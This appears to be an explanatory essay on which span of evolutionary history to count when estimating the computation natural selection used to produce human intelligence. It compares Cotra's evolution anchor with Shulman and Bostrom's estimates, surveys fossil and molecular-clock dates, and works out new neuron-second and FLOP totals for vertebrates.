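# Which span of evolutionary history counts as the search for intelligence

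## What the estimates count, and why the starting date is disputed

Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, in which inherited variations arise at random and spread if they help their carriers leave offspring. Selection has no goal, but several authors have treated it as a search through possible designs for a brain and estimated how much computation the search took. They count the arithmetic operations a computer would need to imitate the nervous systems of the animals that lived during the search. The best-known total, about 10^41 operations, comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which counts from the first neurons (TAI stands for transformative artificial intelligence). Cotra calls this the evolution anchor. The total would be different if the count began with the first vertebrates, the first primates, or the growth of the brain in hominins,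 the members of the human line after its split from the chimpanzee line.

### The argument that needs the number

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) traces the underlying argument to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec pointed out that intelligence had appeared separately in several animal lineages (convergent evolution) and concluded that people could expect to produce it too. He compared this to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that bodies heavier than air can fly long before anyone built an aircraft, and a strong enough engine then made up for poor aerodynamics. Moravec expected computing power to make up for poor theory in the same way.

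Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, bases the argument on two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution could do that, people can probably do it too "before long" (within centuries). He supports the second premise by noting that evolution works without forethought, whereas engineers have some. He also lists ways to resist the argument: evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

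Shulman and Bostrom split the evolutionary argument into two, and only the second requires a rough estimate of how much selection took place. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success is a sign that the problem is not extremely hard, and engineers may then solve it by any method. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers run the search itself using a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidate designs, varies them, tests them and breeds from the best. This second argument works only if computers will soon be fast enough to match, on a human timescale, all the selection in our evolutionary past.

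The total is useful as an upper bound, because much of natural selection acted on things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, which an engineer selecting for intelligence alone could skip. Shulman and Bostrom decline to guess the saving, which for all they know could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The upper bound also holds only if the Earth was not extraordinarily lucky. That is hard to check because of an observation selection effect, since only planets where intelligence evolved contain anyone to study how it evolved.

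Shulman and Bostrom measure the search by nervous activity, so they count neurons rather than organisms. Testing candidates usually takes up most of a genetic algorithm's computing time, and testing a brain requires running it while it develops, learns and acts. Bacteria and other prokaryotes far outnumber insects, at some 4 to 6 × 10^30 against about 10^19, but they have no brains to run. Shulman and Bostrom leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. Someone who thinks that intelligence can evolve only in a physically realistic world would have to add that computation, which could far exceed what the brains require. Shulman and Bostrom think a simpler artificial environment would probably serve better.

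The same reasoning explains the dispute over the starting date. Shulman and Bostrom count only problems that engineers "cannot trivially bypass". Computers run on electricity, so their builders don't have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. The count therefore leaves out the long history of life before nervous systems. It is less clear where this exemption should end. Eric Baum, whom they discuss, thought that some of the relevant work came before neurons, in the organisation of the genome itself. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, by contrast, calls the stretch between chimpanzee and human the most intuitive place for the hard step, meaning an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. A reader who shares that intuition will see little reason to count half a billion years of earlier animal evolution.

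### The formula

All the estimates rest on one multiplication:

cost = duration × animals alive at one time × computation per animal per second

Suppose a dish of 100 nematodes, roundworms about a millimetre long, is kept for an hour. The duration is 3,600 seconds, and the number of animals alive at one time is 100. For the third factor, Cotra assumes that a nematode's nervous system does the equivalent of about 10^4 FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. The total for the dish is 3,600 × 100 × 10^4, or 3.6 × 10^9 FLOP.

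The second factor is the number of animals alive at any one time. If half the worms die during the hour and newly hatched ones replace them, the total computation stays the same, so the number of generations doesn't affect the estimate. Both the population and the typical nervous system changed over evolutionary time, so the formula uses an average for each. Cotra uses today's numbers of very small animals to estimate past numbers, reasoning that those populations have probably stayed similar while the human population has grown enormously.

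Cotra's estimate is a total in FLOP, while Shulman and Bostrom's is the speed in FLOP/s that a computer would need to finish the whole search in one year. Multiplying that speed by about 3 × 10^7, the number of seconds in a year, gives a total that can be compared with Cotra's.

### Four starting dates and the evidence for them

No fossil shows the first neuron, so Cotra dates it indirectly. Virtually all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably appeared at about the same time as animals, some 600 million years ago according to an online database of divergence dates. Later in the same calculation, Cotra gives a figure of about 1 billion years. Moravec had also said a billion, and Shulman and Bostrom use that figure as a deliberately generous one.

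The date for animals is unsettled. In *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024) accept the frond-shaped *Charnia* and its relatives, from 574 million years ago, as the oldest definite animal fossils. These animals seem to have had neither muscles nor nerves. The earliest fossil Carlisle and colleagues accept from the group that includes jellyfish and corals is 561 million years old. Living members of that group have simple nerve nets, so neurons had very likely appeared by then.

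Earlier dates depend heavily on molecular clocks, which convert the genetic differences between living species into time and are calibrated with fossils of known age. Researchers must also set a maximum age, a date at which the group had not yet evolved, which they take from rocks that preserved soft tissue well but contain no animals. Carlisle and colleagues took their maxima from two Chinese deposits, Lantian and Weng'an, and dated the origin of animals to roughly 590 to 600 million years ago. The 2025 review *The evolution of reproduction in Ediacaran–Cambrian metazoans* reports that the range averaged over all their analyses is 613 to 593 million years ago.

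Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, dispute the Weng'an maximum. They studied a deposit in Mongolia with similar microfossils and preservation. It too contains no definite animals, although it formed between about 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. The absence of animals at Weng'an is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Using older deposits as maxima, Lole Durbin and colleagues put the origin of animals at about 800 to 700 million years ago. Chemical traces that they attribute to sponges, from rocks more than 635 million years old, also support an early origin, though Carlisle and colleagues note that others have questioned those traces.

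The objection to Weng'an seems sound, but the older date is less secure than the objection. The molecular clock results depend closely on the maximum age chosen. A maximum of about 590 million years gives an origin at 590 million, and one of about 830 million gives 791 million. The choice of date has little effect on the estimated total for the search, since even the difference between 600 million and a billion years changes it by a factor of only 1.7.

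Vertebrates are easier to date. The last common ancestor of living vertebrates is the most recent population from which they all descend. The fossil limits that Carlisle and colleagues set allowed it to have lived anywhere from 497 to 591 million years ago. When they added genetic data, their average estimates fell between 504 and 510 million years ago.

The oldest fossils that specialists generally accept as primates are about 56 million years old, but molecular clocks commonly date the last common ancestor of living primates to between 65 and 80 million years ago. Some gap is normal, because a group appears in the fossil record only once it has become common and distinctive enough to recognise.

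The hominin line begins with the split from chimpanzees. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) uses genetic differences to date the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Such a date depends on how long a generation lasts, and *Generation Length* (2026) points out that the usual values for apes had no apparent empirical basis. It cites a study that used parentage tests on wild apes and found an average generation of 24.6 years in chimpanzees. That study moved the split back to 7 or 8 million years ago, which agrees better with the fossils. A fair middle figure is 6 to 7 million years. Fossil skulls show that most of the brain's growth came later, in the last 2 to 3 million years. Early hominins had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's, which Moravec put at a third of human size.

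| Starting date | Years ago | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First neurons | 600 million to 1 billion | 1.9 to 3.2 × 10^16 |
| Vertebrates | about 500 million | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Primates | 65 to 80 million | 2.1 to 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Hominin split | 6 to 7 million | 1.9 to 2.2 × 10^14 |
| Main growth of the hominin brain | 2 to 3 million | 6 to 9 × 10^13 |

### Two choices in the word "span"

Choosing a span of evolutionary history means setting a starting date and deciding which animals to count from then on. An all-animals count that begins with primates still includes every insect and worm that has lived since. A lineage-only count includes just the populations from which humans descend.

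The choice of which animals to count can change the estimate far more than the choice of starting date. Shulman and Bostrom put the neurons of all animals alive today at about 10^25, and those of all humans alive at one time before agriculture at fewer than 10^18. Counting only those humans therefore lowers the estimate by seven orders of magnitude if the date is held fixed. Moving the date from 600 million to 6 million years ago lowers it by two if the animals are held fixed.

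There are reasons to count only our ancestors and reasons to count all animals. No beetle passed its genes to a human, so beetles look irrelevant to how the human brain came about. But nothing marked out the successful lineage in advance, so an engineer who repeated the search without knowing the answer would have to search through the failed lineages too. The two counts are easy to confuse. Cotra defines the evolution anchor as the computation in all animal brains, but calculates it from an "average ancestor" with a nematode's nervous system and a population of 10^21. That population is an estimate of the nematodes alive today, which are not our ancestors, so the evolution anchor is in substance an all-animals count.

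### Neuron-seconds and FLOP

Converting nerve cells to computer operations is the least certain step in any of these calculations. Shulman and Bostrom report that very simple models of a neuron need about 1,000 FLOP/s, and that the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a cell's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1,200,000. More detailed models need another three or four orders of magnitude more, while models that treat groups of neurons as a unit can need two or three orders of magnitude less than the very simple ones. The full range is close to ten orders of magnitude, which is larger than the effect of any choice of starting date.

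Neuron counts are much more certain than estimates of computation. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons, a honeybee just under 10^6 and a human close to 10^11. It therefore makes sense to state each total in both neuron-seconds and FLOP. A neuron-second is one neuron alive for one second, so counting them involves no guess about computation. The dish of 100 nematodes comes to about 1.1 × 10^8 neuron-seconds, based on the 302 neurons of the best-studied species, and to 3.6 × 10^9 FLOP.

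The number of FLOP/s per neuron differs from animal to animal. Cotra assumes 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain with 10^11 neurons, or 10^4 per neuron, and 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode with 302 neurons, or about 30 per neuron. Most of this gap comes from the number of synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. Cotra estimates that the nematode has about 7,500 synapses, or 25 per neuron, and that the human brain has 10^14 to 10^15, or at least 1,000 per neuron. The two assumptions nearly agree per synapse, at between 1 and 10 FLOP/s.

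The rate used to convert neurons to FLOP/s can determine which animals seem to matter. Cotra finds that all the world's nematodes together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s, close to the roughly 7 × 10^24 performed by all living humans, although the nematodes have more than 400 times as many neurons. Applying the human rate to nematodes would raise their contribution about 300-fold, as large a change as moving the starting date from 600 million years ago to 2 million. It is safer to convert nematodes and similar animals at 30 FLOP/s per neuron and humans at 10^4. The human rate is a reasonable first guess for other mammals, because their typical cortical neurons also have thousands of synapses. Neither rate is well supported for insects, and a range from 30 to 10^4 is about as precise as the evidence allows.

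## Counting from the first neurons

Shulman and Bostrom, like Cotra, start counting from the first neurons, the cells that link what an animal senses to what it does. A bacterium can swim towards food without neurons, but an animal with even a simple nerve net can combine signals from different parts of its body and respond as a whole, and every later brain builds on that arrangement.

Shulman and Bostrom give an engineering reason for counting from the first neurons. The key insights for artificial intelligence may lie in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They credit this reason to the computer scientist Shane Legg, who used it in 2008 to argue that people could repeat evolution's progress in much less time and with much less computation. Legg accepted that, without such savings, the computing resources available to evolution are far out of reach.

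An engineer simulating evolution can leave out only what already has a substitute, such as metabolism. Nobody has a working fish or ape brain to start from, so by that test the count includes everything that nervous systems achieved. Cotra therefore imagines someone simulating natural selection from a randomly connected nerve net of a few dozen cells. Whether neurons arose once or twice doesn't matter here, because a count of all animals includes both lines.

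The case for counting from the first neurons is strongest if small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, a possibility Shulman and Bostrom call non-hard intelligence. No later point on such a path stands out as the start of the search.

### Cotra's estimate

Cotra's calculation fits on one line:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

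The duration is rounded down. Cotra's dates of 600 million and 1 billion years ago would give totals of 2 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^41 respectively, a small difference in an estimate this rough.

For the number of animals, she uses the middle of her estimated range for nematodes alive today, 10^20 to 10^22. That range alone could move the total tenfold in either direction. She leaves out all other animals with equally small nervous systems.

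Cotra treats a nematode as the "average ancestor" because humans were scarce for almost all of evolutionary history, so tiny animals dominate the average. But a nematode doesn't represent most of the human line, because our ancestors have been vertebrates for about 500 million of the 600 million years since the first neurons.

Multiplying 10^21 worms by 302 neurons each and by 600 million years gives an estimate of about 6 × 10^39 neuron-seconds, without any assumption about FLOP.

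### How much weight the anchor carries

Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is not her best guess but the estimate from the evolution anchor, one of six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to raise economic growth roughly tenfold. Other hypotheses start, for example, from the computation in a single human lifetime or the amount of information in the human genome.

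She gives 10% to the evolution anchor, 80% to the five hypotheses with lower requirements together, and 10% to the possibility that the requirement exceeds all six. She therefore thinks it about 90% likely that an amount on the scale of the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, which makes the anchor close to an upper bound in her forecast. She says one could defend a 25% chance that more is necessary, but she sees no good case for 50%.

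Her main evidence is that machine learning has matched some products of natural selection with a tiny fraction of the computation. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By Cotra's figures, the world's animals perform that much computation in well under a second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish. The same comparison applies to a program with broader skills, the language model GPT-3, which also took about 10^23 FLOP according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

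Cotra also describes two ways natural selection wasted computation. The food and space in a habitat determine how many animals live there, and that number is probably far larger than an efficient search would use. Survival is also a noisy test, since a well-designed animal can die through bad luck. An engineer could use smaller populations and less noisy tests.

She still keeps her estimate centred on 10^41, with a long tail towards lower values, partly because she may have left out computation that should count, such as simulating the DNA of early animals. She calls keeping the higher figure "an easy fudge" to make up for such omissions.

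The anchor has had little effect on the forecast as a whole. Astral Codex Ten reports that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that removing them barely changes the predicted date. The retrospective attributes the forecast's main error, a date in the 2050s that now looks too late, to faster progress in algorithms than Cotra expected. She had expected training to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but it became about three times as efficient.

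### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom multiply 10^19 insects by the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly to get 10^24 insect neurons. This estimate is deliberately high, because although ants have about 250,000 neurons each, most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiply by ten to cover other animals, from copepods (tiny aquatic crustaceans) to birds and mammals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any one time.

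They hold that number constant for a billion years, although insects evolved later than the first animals. The result is about 3 × 10^41 neuron-seconds, more than 50 times the figure for Cotra's worms.

Replaying all this activity in one year means running it a billion times faster than life did. With very simple models of a neuron, at 1,000 FLOP/s each, the calculation is:

10^25 neurons × 10^3 FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s

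Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The upper end comes from the most detailed models, which require about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron.

The lower end, 10^31 FLOP/s, appears to be a mistake. The least computationally demanding models, which treat groups of neurons as a unit, need 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron, two or three orders of magnitude less than the very simple models. That gives a total of 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP/s, at least a thousand times the stated figure. Subtracting the three orders of magnitude twice would produce 10^31, but this explanation is a guess because Shulman and Bostrom do not show their intermediate steps.

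Other figures support the correction. A PsyPost explainer reworks Bostrom's estimate with 10^6 calculations per second for each neuron and gets a total of about 10^39 per second. At one calculation per second for each neuron, the total falls to 10^33. This differs from 10^34 because of rounding, and both are well above 10^31.

Shulman and Bostrom's remarks about computer speed also fit the higher figure better. They say that even a century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they assume a tenfold gain every 6.7 years. After a century, that growth would give about 10^31 FLOP/s, which is roughly their stated lower limit but only a thousandth of 10^34.

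The table gives the speed and the total for each level of detail.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year replay, in FLOP/s | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as a unit | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| More detailed | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

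With the corrected lower limit, Shulman and Bostrom's range begins at roughly Cotra's total and extends ten orders of magnitude above it. The stated lower limit of 10^31 FLOP/s would instead start their range at 3 × 10^38 FLOP, 300 times less than her total.

The estimates also differ on which animals account for most of the computation. Astral Codex Ten, which misstates the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, says that all animals other than nematodes amount to a rounding error. Shulman and Bostrom's estimates for insects cast doubt on that. At 3,000 neurons per insect and a worm's rate of about 30 FLOP/s per neuron, all insects together perform about 10^24 FLOP/s, a tenth of what Cotra assigns to nematodes. At 10^5 neurons per insect and the human rate of 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, they perform 10^28 FLOP/s, a thousand times the nematodes' share. Cotra's figure could therefore be too low by up to three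 orders of magnitude, even as a count of nervous activity alone.

### Worms and insects as part of the search

Critics can object that nearly all this activity took place in animals that natural selection never pushed towards intelligence. Before agriculture, fewer than 10 million humans were alive at any one time. At Cotra's rate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, together they performed less than 10^22 FLOP/s, which is less than a thousandth of her figure for nematodes. It seems strange to count the other 99.9% of the computation as a search for human intelligence.

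Shulman and Bostrom explain why selection often fails to favour intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, so a cleverer animal can leave fewer offspring than a less clever one. In very dangerous surroundings, most animals die before the benefits of learning can outweigh its drawbacks. Where selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, which delays any further improvements that depend on it.

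The search is inefficient in other ways too. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. It can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a very different design would be better.

Shulman and Bostrom can accept all this, because they offer the figure only as an upper bound. But if most of the nervous activity contributed nothing to human intelligence, the bound is a poor guide to how much computation the search would likely take. They acknowledge that running the search on a computer might require efficiency gains of up to thirty orders of magnitude.

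They do say where some of the gains might come from. Legg had proposed testing candidates directly for intelligence, with tests designed so that every small gain in ability raises the score slightly. Such tests might also be short, so judging a candidate could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a whole natural lifetime, which both estimates assume.

An upper bound can also be too low because it leaves out something the search needed. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* points out that neurons respond to stimuli, so simulating them also requires simulating the surroundings that provide the stimuli. Training a program to play Go similarly requires simulating the board as well as the player. The essay does not estimate how much computation a suitable world would need, but it gives two reference points. The computer game Minecraft needs roughly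 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and one supercomputer for modelling the atmosphere runs at 6 × 10^16.

The compute needed to simulate an environment matters more when the brain is small. A world like Minecraft would add less than a thousandth to the compute for one human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s. For a nematode at 10^4 FLOP/s, it would take 50 million times as much compute as the animal's nervous system. Cotra's total would rise from 10^41 to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP if every worm needed its own world, but by only 5% if a billion worms could share one.

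A count made up mostly of tiny animals is therefore especially sensitive to how much computation it takes to simulate their surroundings. The simpler environments that Shulman and Bostrom prefer, such as game tournaments or worlds of symbolic mathematics, would require little. The bound depends on the assumption that general intelligence can evolve in them.

### The case for starting earlier

Some authors think even the first neurons are too late a starting point. The broadest version of this view treats life itself as a form of computation. Antikythera's *Survival* argues that an organism capable of open-ended evolution must contain what the mathematician John von Neumann called a universal constructor, a machine that follows coded instructions to build things, including copies of itself. Such a machine is also a general-purpose computer, so on this account computation is as old as reproduction.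 But that doesn't settle how much of evolution an engineer has to repeat, because computers already copy and execute instructions.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* objects to singling out neurons. When a person learns, brain activity improves the brain, so it makes sense to count that activity. Evolution improves DNA from one generation to the next. A worm's neurons, like its gut and its surroundings, affect the outcome only by affecting its survival and reproduction. The essay therefore counts molecular activity, at one calculation per second for every atom in living things and their environment.

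The essay gives a total of about 10^70 calculations, but its factors multiply to only 10^60: 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a further factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, and 10^16 seconds. The corrected figure is still nineteen orders of magnitude above Cotra's.

The essay is right that selection acts on inherited differences, regardless of how a body produces its behaviour. But this weakens the case for counting atoms. If a worm's neurons matter only through their effects on survival and reproduction, an engineer needs to reproduce only those effects and can ignore most of the molecules behind them. Someone who wants a molecular count has to show that a simpler simulation would lose something essential.

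Cotra raises more limited doubts about her own starting point. Neurons evolved from earlier cells with some of the same abilities, so perhaps the count should include the evolution of those precursors. For animals with very few neurons, adequately simulating their DNA might also take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She doesn't estimate how much computation either the precursors or the DNA would add.

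Simulating the roughly 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes alive at any one time for 3 billion years (about 10^17 seconds), at just one operation per second each, would take about 5 × 10^47 FLOP. That is 5 million times Cotra's total. The longer period accounts for a factor of only five to ten, and the rest comes from the number of cells and the computation assumed for each.

Baum bases his argument for an earlier start on how evolution searches. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, summarises and quotes the relevant chapter of Baum's 2004 book *What Is Thought?* Baum guesses that about 10^35 creatures lived during the search that led to humans. If evolution had tried every possible design in turn, it could have found a program of about 100 bits (binary digits) in that many trials, but not one much longer. Baum estimates that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits long.

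Evolution must therefore have searched much more efficiently than that. Baum imagines a method that finds the best program of *n* bits after *n*^4 trials. For 80 million bits, that comes to about 4 × 10^31 trials, which evolution could have carried out. Palermo cautions that the analogy is loose, since evolution has no single best organism to find. It isn't obvious, for instance, whether humans or ants are fitter.

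Baum thinks evolution achieved this efficiency partly by learning how to search. Early animals acquired a toolkit of genes that control the building of whole body parts. One of them, *ey*, is in effect an instruction to build an eye at a particular place. Once such genes existed, mutations could rearrange useful parts, for example by lengthening the legs or enlarging the brain. Earlier mutations had mostly made meaningless changes to single letters of DNA. Baum also suggests that sexual reproduction speeds up the search, and that introns may too. Introns are stretches of DNA that interrupt genes, and they may make it easier to swap useful pieces between genes.

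On his account, most changes in animal body plans since at least the first animals with matching left and right sides have come from new ways of regulating genes that already existed. Evolution had run for billions of years before it produced them. Counting from the first neurons therefore leaves out most of the evolution that made the later search efficient. An engineer who began with a nerve net and a poor way of encoding variations might need far more trials than evolution did from the same point.

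Engineers have a partial substitute, because they can write programs in reusable modules without first evolving the idea. Baum doubts that ordinary neural networks have an equivalent. Backpropagation, the standard training method, adjusts a network's connection strengths but cannot change the learning procedure itself, whereas evolution changed its own procedure when sexual reproduction arose. An engineer can combine backpropagation with an outer search that varies the learning procedure, but that search's success also depends on how it encodes the variations. Neither Baum's count of creatures nor a total in FLOP measures how many trials were saved by the way the genome encodes variations.

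## Counting from the vertebrates or from the primates

A count that starts later takes some results of earlier evolution as given. If it starts with the vertebrates, these include a brain with a forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. If it starts with the primates, they also include the mammalian brain and the primates' way of enlarging it.

Nobody appears to have published a total in FLOP for either starting point. The totals below are new calculations from published counts of animals and neurons. They use two conversion rates derived from Cotra's figures, 30 FLOP/s per neuron for a nematode and 10^4 for a human. Because they include only vertebrates or only primates, they fall between an all-animals count and a lineage-only count starting from the same dates.

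### The brain plan that vertebrates share

The evidence for an early vertebrate brain plan comes mainly from lampreys, jawless, eel-like fish whose line separated from ours at the oldest split among living vertebrates. If lampreys and mammals have the same brain structure, their last common ancestor probably had it too. The two lines could also have evolved it independently, but this becomes less likely as more of the details match.

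Early anatomists thought lampreys lacked several of the higher brain structures found in jawed vertebrates. *Lampreys and spinal cord regeneration*, a history of research on the animal, describes how molecular and physiological work has reversed that view. For example, lampreys have the embryonic regions that supply certain neurons to the forebrain and the cerebellum.

In *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner (2022) compare the lamprey nervous system with that of mammals, from the spinal cord to the forebrain. They find the same basic organisation throughout, although mammals have far more neurons in almost every part. For instance, lampreys and mammals both have a map of the space around the animal in the roof of the midbrain. Signals from two senses reinforce each other if they come from the same place. The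 map's output turns the eyes and body towards a point of interest or away from a threat.

The match is especially close in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the forebrain that select actions. Their output neurons fire constantly while the animal is at rest, which holds back the centres that produce movement. Neurons in the striatum, the input stage, start an action by silencing the output neurons that hold back one of these centres. A separate pathway opposes movement. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, affects the two pathways through different receptors. Lampreys and mammals share this wiring, the receptors and the main chemical messengers. Suryanarayana and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia are built from modules, each controlling one aspect of behaviour, and that evolution mostly added more of them.

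The outer part of the forebrain, the pallium, contains the region that became the neocortex in mammals. Suryanarayana and colleagues report that the lamprey pallium, once thought to deal mainly with smell, also has a visual area laid out as a map of the retina, an area for touch and an area for movement. Electrically stimulating the movement area makes the animal move its eyes, mouth or trunk, or start swimming. About 22% of the neurons in the lamprey pallium are inhibitory, roughly the same share as in mammals. The lamprey pallium has three layers, whereas the mammalian neocortex has six.

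Some parts of the shared brain plan are rudimentary or unidentified in lampreys. The cerebellum is little more than a rim of tissue, and nobody has yet identified an amygdala, a structure involved in fear. The lamprey's thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, isn't divided into distinct clusters of neurons, while a mouse's has more than 30. It is also unclear whether lampreys have anything like the association areas in which the mammalian cortex combines information. The evidence for an early origin is therefore better for sensing, choosing and moving than for the functions of the association areas.

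Vertebrate brains also contrast with those of simpler relatives such as amphioxus, a small fish-like animal without a backbone. The swelling at the front of its nerve cord has only a few neurons and a limited forebrain. Suryanarayana and colleagues infer that a major development took place between an amphioxus-like stage and the early vertebrates. The best biological reason to start counting from the vertebrates is that the brain changed a great deal just before this point and then kept the same layout for half a billion years. But the change may look more abrupt than it was, because the animals in between are extinct.

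They put the split between lampreys and the line to mammals at about 560 million years ago. That is earlier than the 504 to 510 million that Carlisle and colleagues found on average, but within their fossil-based limits. Using 560 million instead of 500 million would raise a vertebrate total by only 12%.

### Trial-and-error learning

The independent researcher Max Bennett connects this anatomy to the ability to steer. Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, divides the history of the human brain into five stages, each with one new capability that many changes in the brain made possible. In his account, the first animals with matching left and right sides steered by sorting stimuli into good and bad and turning towards or away from them. They could also learn associations, so pain in the presence of light might make light more unpleasant later.

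Early vertebrates then acquired what Bennett calls reinforcing, or model-free reinforcement learning. The animal learns by trial and error which action tends to bring a reward in a given situation. A fish that finds food after turning left at a rock becomes more likely to turn left there again. It doesn't have to imagine the result of turning right. Planning that way requires an internal model of how one situation leads to another, which he dates to the first mammals.

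He suggests how the new brain structures could have produced such learning. Neurons that respond to good things trigger the release of dopamine, which strengthens the active connections between the pallium and the striatum. The basal ganglia gradually learn which sequences of places and stimuli come before dopamine, begin to predict it, and use the prediction to suppress the expected part of the signal. The remaining signal shows whether things went better than the animal expected, so the animal can learn from surprises instead of from every reward.

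*The Dopaminergic Control of Movement* supports part of this account. It concludes that the basal ganglia and their dopamine supply appeared early in vertebrate history, and that lampreys already have the basic machinery for evaluating actions and learning from them. A table by Bennett (2024) places trial-and-error learning at the same stage, along with timing intervals, recognising patterns and mapping space.

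The evidence for the ancestor's anatomy is better than the evidence for when the learning evolved. Shared circuits suggest that the ancestor had the anatomy needed for learning, but they can't show how well it learned. Bennett calls his scheme a model, a useful approximation rather than a complete explanation. He also warns that an ability that first appeared on the human line may exist in other lineages too, since convergent evolution is common.

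### What a vertebrate start assumes

Counting from the vertebrates means assuming that everything before them was either easy or irrelevant to a designer. Some of it looks irrelevant, since an engineer building a mind in software doesn't need muscles or the arrangement of nerves that made steering simple in a body with two matching sides.

It is harder to judge whether the rest was easy, partly because the starting date doesn't settle what engineers can take as given. A count that begins once the vertebrate brain plan is complete leaves out the search that produced the plan. Engineers have a substitute for one part of the plan, since they can already write programs that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaStar, but they have no working copy of the whole arrangement. Someone who thinks that fitting the parts together was difficult should begin the count before the plan existed, back towards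 the first neurons.

Octopuses are an objection to this start, because they learn and solve problems well with brains that evolved separately from those of vertebrates.

### A vertebrate total

Fish account for most of the neurons in any count of vertebrates. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2018) estimates that living fish have between 4.2 × 10^22 and 1.45 × 10^23 neurons. All other vertebrates together, including humans, have at most about 3.5 × 10^21, too few to change the total much.

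The blog starts from an estimate of 10^10 tonnes of fish in the oceans, based on a survey that used sound instead of nets. The species people catch make up about a tenth of this. For the lower figure, the blog assumes the rest have the same mix of sizes as the caught species. For the higher figure, it assumes they are all like bristlemouths, deep-sea fish a few centimetres long that may be the most numerous vertebrates on Earth.

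A bristlemouth is about the size of a zebrafish, so the blog gives it the zebrafish's count of 5 million neurons. For larger fish, it estimates brain mass from body mass and assumes that a gram of any fish brain has as many neurons as a gram of zebrafish brain. That is the weakest step, because researchers have counted neurons only in very small fish. If larger fish have fewer neurons per gram of brain, the lower figure is too high.

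The number of individual fish is very uncertain, but it has a much smaller effect on the total number of neurons. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there?* gives 10^13 to 10^15 or more, and *What's alive right now* gives 10^15. The blog's two assumptions about fish size imply about 2 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^16 fish. The second number is roughly 150 times the first but yields only 3.5 times as many neurons, because both assumptions divide up the same total mass of fish. If brains were a fixed share of body weight, the number of neurons wouldn't change, but it rises somewhat because small fish have larger brains for their weight.

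The total mass of fish matters much more. Reducing Suffering's *One Trillion Fish* cites an estimate of 0.8 to 2 billion tonnes for the oceans, a twelfth to a fifth of the figure the blog uses. A tenth of the mass, with the same mix of sizes, would mean a tenth as many neurons.

The calculation for 500 million years, with today's number of fish neurons held constant, is:

4.2 × 10^22 to 1.45 × 10^23 neurons × 1.6 × 10^16 seconds = 7 × 10^38 to 2.3 × 10^39 neuron-seconds

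Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates a lower total for vertebrates, 1.5 to 5.25 × 10^31 neuron-years, or about 5 × 10^38 to 1.7 × 10^39 neuron-seconds, because it counts fish only from 360 million years ago. The earliest fish probably had very small brains and may have been scarce, so the blog starts when predatory fish had become diverse, which it takes as a sign that prey were plentiful. Starting at 500 million years ago therefore probably overstates the total, though by less than half.

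The 500-million-year count comes to between 2 × 10^40 and 7 × 10^40 FLOP at the nematode rate of 30 FLOP/s per neuron, a factor of 1.5 to 5 below the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. At the human rate of 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, it comes to between 7 × 10^42 and 2.3 × 10^43 FLOP, or 70 to 230 times the anchor.

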